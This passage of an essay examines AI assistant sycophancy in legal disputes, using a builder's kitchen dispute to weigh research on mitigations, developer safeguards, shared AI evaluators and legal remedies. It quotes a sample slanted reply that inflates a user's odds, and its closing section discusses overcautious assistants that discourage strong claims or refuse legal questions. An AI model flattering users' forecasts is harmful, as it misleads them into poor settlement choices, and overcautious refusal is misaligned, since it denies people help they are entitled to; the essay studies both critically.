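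Rephrasing a user's statement as a question may also reduce sycophancy. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, gave three models 40 questions on debatable topics, along with statements that made the corresponding claims. Replies to the questions showed almost no sycophancy. Replies to the statements scored higher by about a quarter of the scale, and higher still when the user sounded certain. Having a model turn the statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. The scoring may exaggerate the benefit, since a plain question contains no opinion to agree with. The study also didn't test any legal topics.

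Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Sweet Talkers*, found no systematic benefit from phrasing prompts as questions in a test of 2,400 prompts about romantic relationships. Their study is weaker because it covered only two models and its automated scores often disagreed with human ones. But they plausibly explain the result by saying that what a user implies matters more than the grammar. For example, "Will I win?" is unlikely to get a neutral answer if the rest of the message calls the homeowner a liar.

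Hiding which party is asking has stronger support. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) wrote 60 disputes about matters such as inheritance, loans and overhanging trees. Each prompt gave both parties' full accounts, labelled one as the user's side and the other as "their" side, and asked which side the model would take. The researchers then swapped the labels. This closely resembles the role-swap test proposed for lawsuits, except that the models chose a side rather than forecasting a court's decision.

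Both models tended to favour the user. For GPT-4.1, swapping the labels had an average effect of 9.3 on the log-odds scale. In an evenly balanced dispute, this would mean a 99% chance of siding with the builder when he is the user and a 1% chance when the homeowner is. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic reversed the bias, changing those chances to about 5% and 95%. Telling it to ignore who the user was reduced the bias but did not remove it.

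A model cannot favour the user in this way if the parties are identified only as "Person D" and "Person Q". The builder could paste both accounts into a new conversation under neutral names, without revealing which is his. He needs the homeowner's account too, because rewriting a one-sided account in the third person may not be enough. When Cheng and colleagues did this to Reddit posts, verdicts barely changed. Dubois and colleagues found that replacing "I" with "the user" helped less than a simple instruction not to be sycophantic.

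He could also ask again from the homeowner's side. Suppose a neutral reading of the file gives him a chance q of winning, and the assistant shifts its estimate by s towards whoever is asking. The average of the two answers is

[(q + s) + (q − s)] / 2 = q

If an assistant puts a user's chances in a dispute with a homeowner at 70% when he asks as himself and 30% when he asks as the homeowner, the average is 50%. Averaging removes the slant only if it is equally strong in both directions, and it doesn't correct an error that shifts both answers the same way. The user may also be tempted to treat the second answer as a list of arguments to rebut.

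A balanced reply is easy to recognize next to a slanted one. Suppose the builder writes that he fitted the kitchen properly, that the homeowner ruined the worktops with hot pans, and that he surely has a strong case. A slanted reply might be:

> Yes, your case is strong. You have a signed contract, you finished the work, and she has cooked in that kitchen every day since. Hot pans can crack worktops. I'd put your chances at about 70%, so I don't think you should let her talk you down.

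A balanced reply to the same message might be:

> I've heard only your side, but your chances look close to even, perhaps 40 to 60%. The contract and the finished work help you. The cracks are a problem, because she can argue that you left the worktops badly supported, and you haven't mentioned any proof that heat caused them. Has anyone independent inspected them? Did she report the cracks before she started cooking? The answers could change my estimate. If a hearing would cost you $2,000, at even odds any settlement above $4,000 is better than going to court.

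The second reply includes the homeowner's best argument and gives the builder a figure to compare with her offer. He could ask for a reply like this, but only if he suspected that he needed one. Few of the Reddit users in the study by Owens and colleagues described checking the AI's advice, and someone who has just heard that he will win has little reason to check it.

### What developers can do

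Developers can build these steps into the assistant so that users don't have to ask for them. A good lawyer may tell a client in private that the case is weak and then argue it as strongly as possible in court. An assistant could separate the two tasks more strictly by estimating the odds before it is told which side the user is on, and only then helping draft a letter or a complaint.

Christian and Mazor tested something similar by showing each model the verdict of a copy that did not know who the user was. This reduced sycophancy far more than any instruction did. However, GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% of the time when it didn't, so some bias returned. A developer could avoid this by showing the user the copy's estimate instead of letting the assistant revise it. The method needs at least one extra model call, and it fails if the documents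 reveal whose they are.

Base rates could make the estimates more realistic. In Cho and Koshiyama's scenarios, they helped more than a warning about optimism did. But the win rates that courts publish come from disputes that did not settle. If builders win half of the trials over cracked worktops, a typical builder does not necessarily have an even chance of winning.

An assistant should also give a range, because nobody can forecast a close case to the nearest percentage point. But self-serving bias could affect how people read the range. If the builder and the homeowner are each told their chance of winning is 40 to 60%, and each remembers the 60, their estimates will be 20 points apart. Giving a single best estimate alongside the range might help.

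Asking for missing facts matters at least as much, since a one-sided account can mislead even an unbiased assistant. For *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026), four lawyers each reviewed ten chatbot conversations in their own field (immigration, foreclosure or personal injury). They criticized the chatbots for not asking for essential facts, but also for requesting sensitive information that the advice did not require. Lawyer-client privilege does not cover what people tell a chatbot, so an assistant should ask only for facts that could change its answer.

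Another option is to train the model to consider people other than the user. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, did this in four steps:

1. The model reads about a conflict and identifies other people whom the advice could affect.
2. It writes ten possible replies, some of them from those people's points of view.
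3. A second copy of the model judges whether each person, including the user, would accept each reply.
4. Training favours replies that everyone would accept over replies that someone would reject.

The training reduced the share of conflicts in which the models cleared both narrators from 62.9% to 26.6%. But on another set of posts, the trained model was more likely than before to blame writers who had done nothing wrong. Training a model to be neutral did not solve the problem. When users described plans to cause harm, the neutral model often took no position but still accepted their framing and validated their feelings.

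These were verdicts on personal quarrels, and the method may work less well for forecasts, because a reply that both parties would accept is not necessarily accurate. If the builder has a 90% chance of winning, for example, the homeowner may well reject an honest forecast.

Training a model to resist pressure can also make it resist evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes between a model that gives in to an unsupported objection and one that changes its answer for a good reason. Existing remedies often improved how a model handled one case but worsened how it handled the other, apparently because the two behaviours rely on overlapping parts of the model. An assistant trained this way might keep telling the builder that his chances are even after he uploads an inspector's report that heat caused the cracks.

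That trade-off may be avoidable. When Bhalla and Gligorić had models consider their answer under the opposite assumption, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to real evidence. But the same method made Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to disagree with confident users, disagree with them even more.

A carefully written standing instruction, or system prompt, is cheaper than retraining. *FIGS* tested one that told models to hold their position under pressure while staying proportionately warm. It reduced sycophancy from 27.4% to 8.2% in GPT-6 Astra and from 64.4% to 24.9% in Gemini 3.8 Flash. A colder prompt reduced it further, but models then withheld validation that users deserved in 8 to 42% of test cases, depending on the model. They almost never did so with the warmer prompt. A developer could therefore let an assistant tell the homeowner that living with a cracked worktop is infuriating,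 as long as it doesn't raise its estimate of her odds to comfort her.

### More caution as the stakes rise

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* proposes controls specifically for legal conversations, which it divides into four stages. First, the assistant explains the law in light of the user's facts. Second, it applies the law to the user's case. Third, it changes its assessment to suit the conclusion the user wants, and fourth, it recommends action or drafts a document. Sycophancy occurs in the third stage and makes the fourth more likely.

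Developers would detect sycophancy with the test described earlier, which *Designed to Agree* calls a test for preference sensitivity. They would run it over whole conversations, because a model can pass on a single question and still drift towards the user's position later. They would also count automatic disagreement as a defect, and withhold from release any model that failed.

Two triggers would make the assistant more cautious during use. The boundary trigger applies when the assistant is about to recommend a course of action or draft a document for the user to file or sign. The assistant would first have to ask for missing facts, separate the user's claims from what the record shows, present the counterarguments and calibrate its confidence. The heightened-risk trigger applies when the user mentions a deadline, possible criminal charges, a final judgment against them or an existing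 lawyer. The assistant would then stop and refer them to a lawyer. Graciela Dela Torre's alleged conversation with ChatGPT about her lawyer would have set off both triggers.

The boundary trigger covers much of what the balanced reply to the builder contained, but it might not apply to a forecast given without advice. If an assistant told the builder he had a 70% chance but did not advise him to refuse $6,000, it would be unclear whether it had made a recommendation, even though the forecast alone could prevent a settlement. Developers could fix this by applying the trigger to forecasts as well.

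The heightened-risk trigger has the opposite problem. Almost every lawsuit has deadlines, so under a strict version the assistant would refer nearly every litigant to a lawyer, including those who can't afford one. The assistant could instead state the deadline, urge the user to get advice before it passes, and keep explaining the law. *Designed to Agree* reports no trial of either trigger.

### A forecast that both sides share

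Sharing one adviser gives opponents the same forecast, instead of the different ones they can get from separate assistants. In early neutral evaluation, an experienced lawyer or retired judge hears a short version of both cases and offers a non-binding opinion on the likely result.

Suppose the builder and the homeowner put his chances at 70% and 30%, and each moves halfway towards the evaluator's forecast.

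| Evaluator's forecast | Builder's estimate | Homeowner's estimate | Settlement range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 30% | None |
| 50% | 60% | 40% | $5,200 to $6,800 |
| 80% | 75% | 55% | $7,000 to $8,600 |

Both forecasts halve the expectation gap and make a settlement possible. But if the true odds are even, the 80% forecast leads the homeowner to pay too much. So a rise in settlements cannot show that an evaluator is accurate. The gap will also widen again if each party later asks a private assistant what the evaluator got wrong.

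The best field evidence for shared forecasts comes from Mexico City's labour court, where personalized predictions increased settlement when the worker was there to receive them. An AI evaluator could offer something similar at low cost. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), a GPT model judged an accident case, and which party was more sympathetic had no significant effect on whether the model followed the law. The same was true of human judges. But the researchers designed the case so that the law gave a definite answer, whereas parties in settlement talks usually need help when the answer is uncertain.

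A settlement figure from an AI can help even if nobody trusts it. *AI Mediation*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, describes a lease dispute in which the landlord wanted $550,000 and the guarantor would pay no more than $120,000. The mediator, Myer Sankary, asked ChatGPT for a number, kept it secret, and got both sides to agree to accept it if they stayed deadlocked. They resumed talks and settled at $270,000, then learned that ChatGPT's number was $275,000. The agreement had ruled out a trial, so the parties may have settled mainly to avoid an unknown number. A single case doesn't show how often this would work.

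Yang and Nyarko ran the most rigorous experiment on a shared AI intermediary. Of the 75 pairs who received an AI's revised terms for the sale of a web domain, 65 (87%) adopted them. Participants with the intermediary rated their satisfaction 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than those without one, although some of that difference could come from the extra attention they received.

The experiment cannot show that an intermediary makes impasse less likely, because the intermediary stepped in only after pairs had agreed. It also left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs and mostly added terms on matters such as payment and the transfer of the domain. The kitchen dispute is mainly about money, though it has some room for such terms, since the builder could replace the worktops himself in return for full payment.

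The timing also made it easier to be frank. Yang and Nyarko argue that a buyer can safely reveal an urgent deadline once the price is fixed, because the seller can no longer exploit it. A litigant who admits a weakness before settling takes a bigger risk. An intermediary used before settlement would need to keep the admission secret and still let it affect the forecast, and the other side could infer from the forecast that something was wrong.

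### What courts and lawmakers can do

Lawmakers could require chatbots to warn their users, although warning people about self-serving bias failed in the accident case. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbot warnings with 2,610 people, who discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner above the chat that identified the chatbot as AI. For others, the banner also warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and in some cases it included a further warning about harm to relationships and well-being.

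The basic label had no detectable effect. The stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as less objective, but did not reliably make them feel less in the right or more willing to repair the relationship. The results are consistent with a benefit of at most about a fifth of a standard deviation. Warnings might work better for forecasts, since users can adjust a probability more easily than a feeling of being wronged. Still, the experiment gives lawmakers little reason to rely on labels.

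Before mediation, courts could send self-represented litigants a form to fill in instead of material to read. The form could ask each party to write down the other side's best argument and estimate the cost of a hearing. The evidence for this is mixed, because listing weaknesses helped students but apparently not practising lawyers with real cases. Court guidance could also suggest that people who use a chatbot give it both sides' documents under neutral names.

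Offer-of-judgment rules, such as California's rules on formal settlement offers, make it costly to refuse a reasonable offer. Suppose the owner of the delivery firm makes the cyclist a formal offer. If she refuses it and loses at trial, she must pay his $15,000 in trial costs as well as her own. If she holds her original estimate of a 60% chance of winning and he puts her chance at 45%, the least she would accept falls from $45,000 to $39,000. The most he would pay falls further, from $60,000 to $51,750, because he expects to recover his costs more often than she expects to pay them.

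The settlement range therefore shrinks from $15,000 to $12,750. If a slanted assistant has raised her estimate to 70%, the range shrinks from $5,000 to $1,250. Like a loser-pays rule, an offer-of-judgment rule widens the gap between what optimistic parties expect from a trial. It could still encourage settlement by frightening people who dislike risk, or by prompting defendants to make a serious offer early. In US federal courts the threat is usually small, because the costs shifted generally exclude lawyers' fees.

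The law on chatbot advice is unsettled. According to Escher and colleagues, US states generally allow nonlawyers to provide legal information but not to apply the law to someone's situation, which counts as unauthorized practice of law. They tested 23 chatbots on prompts based on 65 court cases and judged that 58.4% of the replies crossed this line. Newer models crossed it more often and referred users to lawyers less. Few states have updated their rules for chatbots. In 1999, a federal court held that a program for writing wills and other documents amounted to practising law, and Texas then exempted software that carries a disclaimer.

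Enforcing these rules would be a crude way to deal with sycophancy. They would prohibit a balanced forecast for the builder as well as a slanted one, because both apply the law to his case. The rules also protect lawyers from competition. Although Escher and colleagues favour using them, along with consumer protection law, against harmful advice, they cite research showing that complaints come more often from lawyers than from consumers.

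Product liability would target the assistant's design instead. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that Nippon's $10.3 million suit against OpenAI is a product liability case because the problem lay in how the company built ChatGPT. As of October 2026, no court had ruled on that argument in Nippon's case. Users have fewer options than Nippon's suit might suggest. According to Escher and colleagues, someone who follows bad advice from a nonlawyer generally cannot sue for malpractice, because such a claim depends on a lawyer-client relationship.

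Federal consumer law might also offer a remedy. In July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a company could be deceiving consumers if it secretly steers a model towards goals they did not ask for. The statement mainly concerns state AI laws and does not mention sycophancy. Stanford Law School extends the statement's reasoning to assistants that flatter users to keep them talking, but acknowledges that this is an inference and that a claimant would still have to prove deception.

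Nippon wants a court order forbidding OpenAI to practise law in Illinois. If it won, someone would have to define which answers ChatGPT must refuse and how to measure compliance. A limit on how far forecasts may shift with the user's role would be easier to measure and would still let the assistant answer.

### The cost of too much caution

An assistant that discourages its users can harm them without causing an impasse. Suppose the cyclist has an even chance of winning, the owner knows it, and any settlement splits the difference. If she knows her chances too, they settle at $50,000. If an overcautious assistant persuades her that her chances are only 30%, she will accept as little as $15,000, and they settle at $40,000. If it persuades her that they are below 15%, she drops a claim worth $35,000 after costs. Researchers who judged assistants by settlement rates alone would miss these losses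 and rate this assistant very highly.

Lawsuits against developers could push assistants toward discouraging claims, including strong ones. An insurer that has to answer dozens of motions knows it has suffered a loss and can afford to sue, whereas a tenant who abandons a good claim because a chatbot discouraged her may never learn it was good. A cautious company would therefore worry more about encouraging weak claims than about discouraging strong ones.

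Refusing legal questions altogether is the most extreme form of caution. *Designed to Agree* argues against having an assistant refuse once the conversation turns to the user's own case, because a personalized explanation may be the only help readily available to people who can't afford a lawyer. Refusal would also leave them with their own biases. An ordinary chatbot narrowed disagreements in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, and if the same held for lawsuits, refusal could cause more settlement talks to fail.

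Escher and colleagues give reasons to be stricter in some fields. The lawyers in their study found incomplete, misleading and sometimes dangerous advice, and a mistake in an immigration case can lead to deportation, which correcting the advice later won't reverse. The builder and the homeowner risk much less. An assistant could reasonably insist on a lawyer in the immigration case and still give the builder an estimate.

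Developers can check for overcorrection by including tests in which the user has a strong claim. If a landlord has admitted in writing that he kept a tenant's deposit for no reason, and she asks about her chances, the assistant should tell her they are very good. It fails her if it says her chances are even or only tells her to see a lawyer.
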